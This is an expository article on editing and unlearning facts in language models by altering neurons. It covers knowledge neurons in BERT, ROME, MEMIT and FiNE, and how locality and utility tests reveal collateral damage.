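# Editing and unlearning knowledge by altering neurons, and testing what the model can still do

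## What a neuron contributes and what an edit can damage

A large language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights come to store much more than grammar, including capital cities, home addresses, passages of novels and the steps of a chemical synthesis. Some of this information is wrong or goes out of date, and the model's developer would rather the model did not have some of it. Retraining from scratch on cleaned-up text would fix either problem, but it is almost always too expensive to do for a single fact. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to alter the trained model, and one family of methods edits individual neurons, the smallest parts that seem to carry knowledge.

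Model editing and unlearning have different goals. Model editing changes a stored fact so that the model gives a new answer. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, define a successful edit as one after which the model gives the new answer to the edited question and closely related questions, and responds to every unrelated input exactly as it did before. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. According to Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, an editor has a particular replacement in mind, while unlearning need not replace the removed knowledge with anything.

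Whether to use editing or unlearning depends on the problem. A wrong or outdated fact calls for editing. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that unlearning is poorly suited to facts the model has invented, because there is no particular training example behind them to remove. Private data is the classic case for unlearning. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a widely used unlearning benchmark, gives the example of a private person who appears in one Wikipedia article and wants to be removed from the model, as "right to be forgotten" laws may one day require. The worry with copyrighted text is that the model will reproduce it, so Shankar and colleagues think it is usually enough to stop the output. They set a much higher standard for hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a biological agent or break into a network,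 because an adversary who has the model's weights can search them for knowledge that the model no longer readily outputs.

### The feed-forward layer as a sum

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running state for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each layer adds to it. After the last layer, the model scores each candidate next token by comparing the state with that token's vector. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, or MLP layers, work on one token's state at a time and hold about two-thirds of the parameters.

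Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of such a layer as a sum. Leaving out a constant term, it is

FF(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).

Here x is the running state that enters the layer, and each i is one neuron. The neuron compares x with a fixed input vector kᵢ, and a simple function f (often one that turns negative numbers into zero) converts the match into a single number mᵢ, the neuron's activation. The activation varies with the input, but the output vector vᵢ is fixed after training, so the neuron can only add more or less of the same vector to the running state.

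Geva and colleagues interpret k as a key that matches some pattern in the text and v as a value that records what tends to come next. They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen neurons, they collected the 25 training snippets that activated it most, and graduate students looked for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron responded to text ending in "substitutes" and another to text about television shows.

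The evidence for values is weaker. In the upper layers, the token that v favoured most was the actual next token of the neuron's top snippet for at most 3.5% of neurons. That is thousands of times better than chance but still a small minority, and in the lower ten layers the rate was close to zero. Neurons also act together. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer as a whole favoured a token that none of its neurons favoured individually. An attempt to find one fact in one neuron is therefore unlikely to succeed.

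Most current models, including Llama and Qwen, use a gated design called SwiGLU. Each neuron has two input vectors, and its activation is the product of two values, each computed from the running state with one of those vectors. The neuron still adds its activation times one fixed output vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that the activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so the same neuron may add its vector in one sentence and subtract it in another.

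### Ways to alter a neuron

The formula leaves only a few places to intervene. Run-time ablation sets mᵢ to zero while the model processes a prompt. This leaves the weights unchanged, so an operator can switch the neuron off for one prompt and back on for the next. Setting the output vector vᵢ to zero has the same effect on any given input, but the change is saved in the weights and applies to every later input.

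Rescaling multiplies a neuron's activation or output vector by some factor. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, both zeroed and doubled the activations of chosen neurons. Rescaling even a few neurons can have a large effect. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, cut the toxicity of text from the model GPT-2 by almost half by scaling up ten output vectors.

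Rewriting puts new content into vᵢ. To update a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the vector for the old answer from vᵢ and added a multiple of the vector for the new one. The key doesn't change, so the neuron activates on the same inputs as before and now adds the new content for all of them, including any unrelated to the fact.

The last option is to fine-tune only the chosen neurons and freeze the rest of the model. If the neurons' keys are trained too, the inputs that activate each neuron can change, which makes the result harder to predict from the formula.

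Most methods choose which neurons to edit using an attribution score, which estimates how much one neuron contributes to a given output. Dai and colleagues computed this score with integrated gradients, a technique that tracks how the answer's probability changes as the neuron's activation rises from zero.

### A worked example

A neuron's contribution to a token's score is its activation multiplied by a fixed number for that token, which measures how well the neuron's output vector lines up with the token's vector. Geva and colleagues derived this in 2022, and it makes the effect of an ablation easy to work out by hand.

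Suppose a model can complete "The capital of Ireland is" with only two tokens, "Dublin", which has a score of 5, and "London", which has a score of 3. Scores become probabilities through exponentials, so "Dublin" has a probability of e⁵/(e⁵ + e³), or 0.88. One neuron has an activation of 2 and adds 1.5 points per unit of activation to "Dublin", so it supplies 3 of the 5 points. It adds nothing to "London". Ablating the neuron lowers the score for "Dublin" to 2 and its probability to 0.27. The model then answers "London", so the edit appears to have removed the fact.

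In a sentence about a poet's nationality, the same neuron also has an activation of 2. "Irish" scores 4 and "Scottish" 3.5, so "Irish" has a probability of 0.62. The neuron's output vector is the same as before, and it adds 0.5 per unit of activation to "Irish" and nothing to "Scottish". The ablation therefore lowers the score of "Irish" to 3 and its probability to 0.38. "Scottish" is now the more likely answer, a change the edit was not meant to cause. This is a small example of the utility problem, where utility means everything the altered model should still be able to do.

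Weakening the neuron only partly does not help in this case. At half strength, "Dublin" is still the top answer, with a probability of 0.62, but "Irish" and "Scottish" are already tied. "London" overtakes "Dublin" only when the neuron falls below a third of its original strength, and by then the model gets the poet's nationality wrong. The neuron contributes three times as much to "Dublin" as to "Irish", but "Irish" fails first because its lead over "Scottish" was so small. An attribution score for the capital would not have shown that the nationality would fail first.

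Rewriting could in principle do better by removing only the part of the output vector that points towards "Dublin". How much better depends on how much the vectors for "Dublin" and "Irish" overlap, and vectors for related words probably overlap somewhat. The arithmetic also covers only the neuron's direct effect. Later layers use the running state too, and they may reduce the damage or make it worse.

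The two sentences in the example at least have Ireland in common, but a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the standard example of a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Ablating such a neuron to remove one subject could damage what the model knows about the other. Researchers disagree about how many neurons are like this, and Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most are understandable. But examples are not hard to find. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in the 28th layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it concerns the Gospel writer John. Removing it to make the model worse at hacking might well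 weaken its knowledge of the Bible.

### The usual tests

Yao and colleagues illustrate the tests for editing with an edit that changes the model's answer about which university Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. Efficacy, which they call reliability, is the share of edited questions that get the new answer. Generalisation is the same share on paraphrases of the question. Portability covers what follows from the edit, so the model should now say that Humphrey studied in Ann Arbor instead of Dublin. It also covers questions that use another name for the subject or reverse the relation.

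Edits tend to look shallow when tested for portability, which is whether the model can reason from the edited fact. In trials with the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, ROME, a method that rewrites a whole weight matrix rather than single neurons, scored 99% on efficacy and 95% on paraphrases, but only 51% on questions one step of reasoning away from the edit.

Locality is the share of unrelated facts whose answers an edit leaves unchanged. It is the most direct test of collateral damage, but the score depends heavily on which unrelated facts are tested. Yao and colleagues tested T-Patcher, which adds one new neuron per correction, on GPT-J. Locality was 96% on the ZsRE dataset, where the unrelated questions come from a separate collection, but only 8% on CounterFact, where they come from the same kind of facts as the edits.

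The likely explanation, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), which introduced ROME and CounterFact, is that edits mostly damage facts about neighbouring subjects, and a random fact is seldom about one. One edit in the paper changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. With two of the rival methods, the model also placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in medicine. Plain fine-tuning of GPT-2 XL lowered accuracy on ZsRE's random facts only from 24.2% to 23.2%, but on CounterFact's neighbouring subjects, the share of cases in which the model still gave the true answer a higher probability than the edited one fell from 78% to 40%. In the worked example, a locality test built from questions about Peru would have missed the damage to facts about the poet.

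Efficacy is measured differently on ZsRE and CounterFact, so scores on the two datasets cannot be compared directly. On ZsRE, an edit succeeds only if the new answer is the model's top choice, while on CounterFact the new answer only has to become more probable than the old one.

Other tests cover text less related to the edit. Researchers often compute perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text, on ordinary text before and after a change. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it had 20 equally likely tokens to choose from. Perplexity can reveal that a model has broken down, but narrow damage barely changes it because it is an average over all the tokens. If the drop in the probability of "Irish" from 0.62 to 0.38 happened once in every thousand tokens and nothing else changed, perplexity would rise by about 0.05%.

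General benchmarks have a similar limitation. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, and GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems. A steady score on both is good evidence that the model can still reason and recall in general, but little evidence about how it behaves close to the removed material. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearned models, tests one such case by putting a question about forgotten material and a question about retained material in the same prompt. For one common unlearning method, a score for overlap with the correct retained answer fell from 0.59 when the retained question was asked alone to 0.38 in the combined prompt.

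In unlearning, the forget set is the data whose influence should disappear, and the retain set is the data on which the model should remain as it was. The standard of comparison is a reference model trained from the start without the forget set. Qiu and colleagues note that training such a reference is usually impractical for a full-size language model, because the training data is so large and outsiders cannot access it. Experimenters therefore briefly fine-tune a model on some invented facts and then try to remove a few of them. Producing the reference then takes little compute, since only the fine-tuning has to be repeated. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this approach, with a reference model fine-tuned on the retain set alone.

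*Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) takes the retrained model's score on the forget set as the number to match, because the lowest possible score is the wrong target. The paper points out that a model that outputs gibberish to every prompt would score close to zero and be useless. The retrained model never saw the forget set, but it still writes fluent answers, and some of them will overlap with the truth by luck or sensible guessing.

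## Knowledge neurons in BERT: switching off about four neurons per fact

Most work on editing individual neurons goes back to Dai and colleagues, who in 2021 used the name "knowledge neurons" for the few neurons that, they argued, express a single fact. They studied BERT, which fills in blanks instead of writing text from left to right. It uses the words on both sides of a blank to give every word in its vocabulary a probability of belonging there. If BERT puts "Dublin" in the blank of "The capital of Ireland is ___", it contains the fact in at least one sense, and an experimenter can look for the neurons that contributed to the answer.

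Dai and colleagues used BERT-base, which is small by current standards, with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. They took their facts from ParaRel, a dataset in which experts wrote several templates for each relation, so that each fact yields several differently worded prompts. They dropped relations with fewer than four templates, which left 34 relations, 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts.

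### Choosing the neurons

Suppose BERT reads a prompt, and one neuron at the position of the blank has the activation m̄. An experimenter can hold that activation at some other value m and read off P(m), the probability that the model now gives to the correct answer. Dai and colleagues define the neuron's attribution score as

Attr = m̄ × ∫₀¹ P′(αm̄) dα,

where P′ is the slope of P, the rate at which the answer's probability changes with the activation. As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation climbs from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up the slopes on the way. In practice they add up 20 of them at evenly spaced points:

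Attr ≈ (m̄/20) × [P′(m̄/20) + P′(2m̄/20) + … + P′(m̄)].

The earlier example of Ireland's capital shows how a single slope can underestimate a neuron's effect. The neuron has an activation of 2, and "Dublin" has a probability of 0.88 with the neuron on and 0.27 with it off. At full activation the probability is near its ceiling, so the slope is shallow, and multiplying it by the activation gives only 0.32. The 20-step sum gives 0.605, close to the exact integral of 0.612.

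That exact value equals the difference between the two probabilities because adding up a slope gives the total change. The exact score is therefore always P(m̄) − P(0), the probability the answer would lose if the experimenter switched off that one neuron and changed nothing else. So a high-scoring neuron is, almost by definition, one where switching it off lowers the answer's probability.

A neuron could score highly on one prompt because it helps with the grammar or with the word "capital". Dai and colleagues assume that such neurons stop scoring highly when the wording changes, while the neurons for the fact itself continue to. So they score every neuron on every wording of the fact, and keep those that reach at least a fifth of a wording's highest score in more than a set share of the wordings. With nine wordings, this takes about 13 seconds per fact.

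The share starts at 70%. For each relation, the experimenters move it up or down in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five. The overall average was 4.13, but they had more or less set that number in advance by choosing this range. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that when the share stays at 70%, the average in BERT ranges from 0.17 neurons for one relation to 29 for another.

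The neurons look fairly specific. Two facts from different relations shared 0.09 knowledge neurons on average, and two facts from the same relation shared 1.23. As a baseline, Dai and colleagues ran the same procedure using each neuron's activation instead of its attribution score. This gave about as many neurons per fact, 3.96, but facts from different relations shared 1.92 of them, so many of these neurons probably respond to almost any prompt. The overlap of 1.23 within a relation matters for what the model can still do, because switching off the neurons for Ireland's capital will, on average, also switch off one that contributes to the capital of some other country.

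### Switching the neurons off and turning them up

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing the baseline neurons lowered the probability by only 1.5%, and doubling their activations lowered it by 1.3%. The paper's first version had larger effects for the knowledge neurons, 37% and 46%, according to the news site Synced (2021).

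These are relative changes, so a 29% drop would lower the probability of "Dublin" from 0.88 to about 0.62, and it would still be the model's answer. In a 2021 LessWrong thread about the paper by Dai and colleagues, a sceptical commenter made a similar point about the first version, saying that most of BERT's knowledge of a fact seemed to remain after its knowledge neurons were switched off.

The same commenter doubted that the attribution method mattered much, because it might just be a noisy search for neurons whose removal does harm. The formula supports this doubt. If the score already estimates the effect of ablation, it is not very surprising that ablating the top-scoring neurons lowers the answer's probability. The baseline is also easy to beat, since a neuron can have a high activation without affecting this particular answer. The experiment does establish that about four of the 36,864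 neurons are enough to change the answer's probability by nearly a third, across differently worded prompts.

The side effects are harder to judge. In the paper's first version, switching off one fact's neurons lowered the probability of other correct answers by 0.4% on average, which the paper described as almost no change. The LessWrong commenter thought this was rather a large drop for about six neurons, because BERT is trained with a random tenth of its neurons switched off and should tolerate losing a few.

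Dai and colleagues also tested what activates the neurons using text from the web. For each fact, they collected up to ten passages that mention both the subject and the answer, then blanked out the answer. The knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these passages, against 0.019 on passages that mention only the subject and −0.018 on random ones. For Ireland's capital, a sentence describing Dublin as the country's capital and largest city produced an activation of 5.77, and one describing it as an iconic destination produced 1.27. So the neurons respond to more than the two names. The LessWrong commenter questioned this evidence too, arguing that if the search picks a neuron because it responds to a country, a city and the word "capital" together, its activation will tend to fall when one of the three is missing, whatever the neuron does.

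### Rewriting facts and erasing relations

To update facts, Dai and colleagues rewrote neurons' output vectors, giving the new answer's vector eight times the weight of the old answer's. They first excluded any neuron shared by at least a tenth of the relation's facts, to avoid altering those facts. They tested ten facts per relation, each with a randomly chosen new answer of the same type, such as another city. The model's top answer changed in 48.5% of cases, to the intended answer in 34.4% and to some other word in about 14%. Rewriting the same number of random neurons changed the answer in 4.7% of cases and never to the intended one.

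The update succeeded 34.4% of the time, against zero for random neurons, but random neurons are a weak control because rewriting a neuron that is nearly inactive on the prompt has almost no effect. As the LessWrong commenter argued, adding a word's vector to any strongly active neuron should push the model towards that word. A better control would rewrite neurons that are active on the prompt but have low attribution scores. The activation baseline could have supplied such neurons, but the update experiment does not include it.

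The other case study was an early attempt at unlearning and the first real utility test for this family of methods. Dai and colleagues picked four relations that often involve personal information. For each relation, they took the 20 knowledge neurons that occurred most often across its facts and set their output vectors to zero. They then compared perplexity on prompts about the erased relation and on prompts about other relations.

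| Erased relation | Perplexity on the erased relation | Perplexity on other relations |
|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 → 2,996 (+107%) | 120.3 → 121.6 (+1%) |
| Citizenship | 28.0 → 38.3 (+37%) | 143.6 → 149.5 (+4%) |
| Occupation | 2,279 → 5,202 (+128%) | 120.1 → 125.3 (+4%) |
| Work location | 58 → 140 (+141%) | 138.0 → 151.9 (+10%) |

Erasing the neurons clearly did more damage to the targeted facts than to others, but BERT may not have forgotten much. If these figures cover only the blank (the LessWrong commenter found the first version unclear on this), a perplexity of 1,450 means that BERT typically gave the right birthplace a probability of 1 in 1,450 before anything was erased, so it had little knowledge of birthplaces to lose. BERT did know something about citizenship, but there the typical probability fell only from 1 in 28 to 1 in 38, which is too small a drop for someone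 who wanted their nationality removed.

The right-hand column is a limited measure of utility. It averages over many relations, so it can hide heavy damage to one of them. If all 33 remaining relations had equal weight and the 10% rise after erasing work location came entirely from one closely related relation, such as employer, perplexity on that relation would have risen about 24-fold. The prompts also vary little. Each is a short encyclopaedic sentence with one word missing, like the prompts used to choose the neurons. People mostly used BERT for other tasks, such as classifying reviews or finding the answer to a question in a passage, and perplexity on cloze prompts is very weak evidence of whether it could still do them. Finally, there was no control with 20 random neurons, so it is unclear how much of the damage to other relations would have come from erasing any 20 neurons.

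### Neurons for "these" and "those"

If knowledge neurons hold facts, the search that finds them should presumably fail when there is no fact to find. Niu and colleagues tested the search on grammar using BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical feature, including 1,000 pairs such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They blanked out the determiner ("those" or "that") and otherwise followed the original method, including the adjustment to between two and five neurons.

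The search worked as well for grammar as for facts. It found the same neuron in BERT for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another for most nouns paired with "this" or "that". It found neither neuron for nouns of the other grammatical number. Both were in the upper layers, like the neurons for facts, and the attribution patterns for grammar were about as consistent from prompt to prompt as those for facts.

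Switching off the plural neuron also made BERT less likely to use plural words that had played no part in the search, such as "two", "both" and "several". The word "scattered" became less likely too, although it can also come before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Because "scattered" comes before plurals more often, Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule for number. They say feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns", which they distinguish from knowledge.

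Niu and colleagues also found that the edits seldom changed BERT's choice. "This" became about four times as likely as before and "these" less than half as likely, yet accuracy on the 1,000 pairs fell only from 100% to 94.8%, the largest drop in any of the four sets of sentences they report. They argue that the model can't be storing the answer in a neuron if removing that neuron so rarely changes the answer. For facts, they cite Yao and colleagues, who tested the original updating method on larger models. On GPT-J it produced the new answer in 11% of cases on ZsRE and under 2% on CounterFact. The best result was 48%, with T5-XL on CounterFact.

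ROME, which edits a whole weight matrix, rarely has this problem. Its edits took hold in 96% to 100% of cases on GPT-2 XL and the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Niu and colleagues therefore tested whether those edits behave like changes of belief. In the synonym test, they changed a person's field from, say, philosophy to linguistics and checked whether the model gave "linguist" a higher probability than "philosopher". It did in 52% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 58% on Llama 2. In the symmetry test, they changed a country's capital, or the country that a city is the capital of, and asked the reverse question. The edit carried over in only 24% to 25% of cases on GPT-2 XL and 33% to 34% on Llama 2. In one example, they edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain.

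The symmetry figures probably overstate the problem. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model must rank "Canada" above "Italy" as the ending of "Rome is the capital of", although the edit didn't specify that Rome was no longer Italy's capital. The synonym results are harder to dismiss, because someone who works in linguistics is a linguist, so an edit to one statement should also change the other.

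Whether these results refute the original claim depends on what it means to store a fact. If it means holding the fact in a form the model can use in any wording, in either direction and as a step in reasoning, these neurons don't store facts. On a weaker definition, a neuron stores a fact if its output vector makes the right answer more likely in contexts about that fact. The results from BERT support that weaker claim, and the plural neuron doesn't contradict it, because feed-forward layers aren't designed to separate grammar from facts. But the grammar experiment shows that a successful search isn't by itself evidence of knowledge, because the same search also succeeds for "these" and "those". The difference matters for unlearning, because deleting a pattern of words may leave the fact available to anyone who words the question differently.

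### Generative models

BERT answers with a single word, while most current models write whole sentences. The attribution formula needs only a small change to handle longer answers. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) replaces the probability of one word with the sum of the log probabilities of all the answer's tokens. The amount of computation is a bigger obstacle. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* notes that the repeated forward and backward passes limit the use of integrated gradients on models with millions of neurons.

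Researchers have nonetheless rerun the search on several generative models, with discouraging results. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption that different wordings of a fact lead to the same neurons. For each fact, they collected the neurons found for any wording and computed the share found for more than one wording. They called a fact inconsistent if this share fell below a fixed cut-off. In GPT-2, 44% of facts were inconsistent, compared with 60% in Llama 2 7B and 84% in Llama 3 8B. The share averaged only 3% to 4% for inconsistent facts, and even for consistent facts it averaged between 16% and 21%. Two other attribution methods gave nearly the same proportions.

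They then erased facts by zeroing the weights of the chosen neurons, and measured perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text, which Dai and colleagues had not done. The results for Llama 3 show how much depends on the wording:

| Facts | Neurons zeroed | Success on the original wording | Success on other wordings | Locality | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | From one wording | 28% | 30% | 83% | 4% |
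| Inconsistent | From one wording | 34% | 4% | 90% | 5% |
| Consistent | From all wordings | 30% | 35% | 80% | 18% |
| Inconsistent | From all wordings | 36% | 40% | 50% | 105% |

For an inconsistent fact, the model can still answer nearly all the other wordings after the neurons from one wording are zeroed. Zeroing the neurons from every wording erases the fact more often, but most attempts still fail, and it doubles perplexity on unrelated text and changes half of the unrelated answers. The perplexity figures are rough because they come from only five passages at a time, but that doesn't explain a gap as wide as 5% to 105%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons are tied more to the question than to the fact, and that attention selects which of them to use.

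One possible reason is that separate sets of neurons can each store the same fact. Chen, Cao and colleagues describe such sets in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, and report that they also help to store other facts. If so, removing one set won't remove the fact, and removing all of them will damage other facts. Many neurons besides the top scorers may also influence the output. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, found a roughly linear relationship between neurons' activations and a model's outputs, and criticised earlier work for looking only at the few neurons with the largest effects.

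Balogh (2026) goes further in *Darkness Visible*, arguing that the search can pick out neurons unrelated to the fact. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, eight neurons each ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of 20 factual prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh's explanation is that these neurons push the model towards common words like "the" and "in", while the fact itself arrives through attention.

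The rise is odd, since setting a single neuron with a positive attribution score to zero should lower the answer's probability. Either the ranking also counted large negative scores, or the 20 neurons behave differently together. The experiment is also small, and Balogh leaves open whether BERT works the same way. There is some reason to think it doesn't, because comparing wordings of one fact would not filter out neurons that respond to every fact. If BERT had such neurons, there would have been a large overlap between the neurons found for different relations, but that overlap was only 0.09 neurons.

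Defenders of localisation can therefore still claim a real, fairly specific effect in BERT. For larger models, their best evidence concerns whole relations. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons in Llama 2 whose outputs best separate prompts about one relation, such as who runs a company, from prompts about others. They zeroed the top 3,000 and tested the model on 50 facts whose subjects had played no part in the selection. Accuracy fell noticeably for most of the 12 relations, whereas zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The chosen neurons must therefore contribute to the relation in general, not just to facts about particular subjects.

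This localisation is much coarser. Liu and colleagues count every column of the three feed-forward matrices as a neuron, which gives 835,584 in the 7B model. Their 3,000 neurons are therefore about 0.4% of the total, compared with about 0.05% for the 20 neurons per relation that Dai and colleagues zeroed in BERT. Zeroing more neurons erased more facts, but accuracy reached zero for only one relation, the country of a landmark, and only in the 13B model.

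The neurons were not exclusive to their relations either. In the 7B model, 2,053 of the 3,000 neurons for people's fathers were also among the 3,000 for their mothers, and switching off the father neurons made the model worse at naming mothers. This is perhaps to be expected, since the two sets of prompts were largely about the same people. But switching off the neurons for stars' constellations also made both models worse at identifying landmarks' continents, an effect that a locality test limited to obviously related facts would have missed.

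## Rewriting facts through selected neurons in larger models

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, confirmed that the updating method used on BERT rarely works on generative models. Its efficacy on GPT-J, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B was only 17% to 21%, lower than the models' 22% to 27% before any editing. ROME (2022) had more success by rewriting a whole layer's output vectors instead of editing individual neurons. Later methods again edited small sets of neurons, mainly to do less damage to other facts.

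### How ROME and MEMIT rewrite a layer

ROME uses causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. The experimenter runs the model three times. In the first run, the experimenter gives the model a normal prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and records the model's hidden states. In the second, the experimenter adds random noise to the subject's tokens, which obscures the subject and makes the correct answer, "Seattle", much less likely. The third run repeats the second but restores one of the recorded states. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information about the answer.

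*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports this test for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The paper concludes that the model recalls facts in its middle feed-forward layers as it processes the end of the subject's name.

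ROME then edits the matrix W that contains all the output vectors of one such layer. Let m* be the list of the layer's activations at the subject's last token, averaged over a set of short random texts that end with the subject. The layer's normal output is Wm*. An optimiser searches for a different output, y*, that leads the model to the new answer without much changing how it continues "[subject] is a". The update is

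Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹m*)ᵀ, where Λ = (y* − Wm*) / ((C⁻¹m*)ᵀm*).

C is a matrix that records which activations tend to occur together in Wikipedia text. The edit adds Λ, multiplied by the ith entry of C⁻¹m*, to the output vector of neuron i. These entries are almost never exactly zero, so the edit changes nearly every neuron in the layer. In Llama 2 7B, that is 11,008 neurons and 45 million weights.

The formula also shows how an edit can spread. *SCAN* (2026) points out that changing these weights is equivalent to adding a perturbation to the running state, equal to the weight change times the activations. For ROME, an input with activations m therefore shifts the layer's output by s × (y* − Wm*), where

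s = (C⁻¹m*)ᵀm / (C⁻¹m*)ᵀm*.

When m equals m*, s is 1 and the layer outputs exactly y*. An input for which s is 0.5 gets half the change, regardless of its subject. ROME uses the update that least disturbs the layer's other stored associations, but it can't avoid disturbing inputs whose activations resemble m*. *Edit Less, Achieve More* (2025) likewise criticizes layer-wide methods in general for causing forgetting by altering neurons unrelated to the target.

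An edit is most likely to unintentionally change other facts about the same subject. In a left-to-right model, the words after a name don't affect how the model processes the name. The activations at "Smart" are therefore identical in "Jean Smart works as" and "Jean Smart was born in", and the edited layer makes the same change in both. Only later processing can distinguish the two prompts.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduces MEMIT, which extends this approach to large batches of facts and spreads the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that both methods balance the same two aims, storing the new facts and preserving the layer's other outputs. ROME requires an exact fit to the new fact, while MEMIT uses the best overall fit, which can be calculated directly for a whole batch. In Llama 2, MEMIT changes about five times as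 many weights as ROME.

ROME did well on the locality test in its own paper. On CounterFact's neighbouring subjects, GPT-2 XL's score fell only from 78% to 75%. But that test covers the same relation for different subjects. Pan and colleagues mostly tested other relations for the same subject, and found that only 49% of Llama 2's answers stayed the same after a ROME edit. In one example, they changed the occupation of the actress Jean Smart to cello teacher. After the ROME edit, the model also gave her birthplace as the Czech Republic, and after the MEMIT edit, as Hungary.

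### Whether tracing shows where to edit

ROME is based on the assumption that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine layers, then applied ROME at each of those layers and measured how much of the possible rise in the new answer's probability the edit achieved. At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, whereas the assumption predicts a positive correlation. In most other layers it was near zero.

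The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. This was a slightly unfair test of tracing, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible rise in every layer tested except the last, so there was very little variation left to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, on five versions of the task. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. One of the five versions was to erase a fact without replacing it, so the objection applies to unlearning as well.

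Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override what other layers contribute to the running state. A model could keep a fact in layer 17 and still be easy to edit at layer 6. On this view, tracing correctly shows where information about the answer is present, but this doesn't establish where to intervene. They don't conclude that tracing is useless, since it drew attention to the subject's last token, a good place to edit. They compared whole layers, in models of up to six billion parameters, so their experiments don't show whether choosing particular neurons helps.

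### FiNE and the choice of neurons

Pan and colleagues accept this criticism of causal tracing and think the problem is a lack of precision. Their method, FiNE, scores every neuron by its direct contribution to each token of the old answer, as in the worked example about Ireland's capital. The scoring uses each neuron's activation at the prompt's last token and takes only one pass through the model. FiNE then selects the five highest-scoring neurons for each answer token, from any layer except the last three.

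It then learns a separate vector to add to each selected output vector, and leaves all other weights unchanged. The training raises the probability of the new answer, while penalizing both changes to the model's predictions earlier in the prompt and repetition of the new answer. Training stops when the new answer reaches a probability of 0.9, or after 50 steps. In Llama 2, an average edit changes 24 output vectors, or about 97,000 weights.

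The selected neurons generally look relevant to the facts being edited. For the fact that the actress Pooja Hegde is an Indian citizen, the top neuron in GPT-J favours tokens such as "Delhi", "Gujarat" and "Mumbai". To test whether the selection matters, Pan and colleagues repeated the edits with randomly chosen neurons. The table gives percentages for GPT-J, Llama 2 and Llama 3, in that order.

| Method | Efficacy | Edit holds for other names of the subject | Locality on other facts about the subject |
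|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99 / 99 / 99 | 74 / 72 / 75 | 37 / 49 / 42 |
| MEMIT | 100 / 98 / 99 | 57 / 76 / 73 | 53 / 45 / 40 |
| FiNE | 100 / 100 / 100 | 91 / 90 / 90 | 84 / 93 / 91 |
| FiNE with random neurons | 86 / 99 / 100 | 61 / 74 / 79 | 85 / 89 / 84 |

FiNE clearly beats ROME and MEMIT on locality, but so does the version with random neurons. So most of the gain must come from changing so few neurons or from how FiNE trains the change, and relatively little from finding the right neurons. The selection matters more when the prompt uses another name for the subject, where using random neurons lowers the score by 11 to 30 percentage points.

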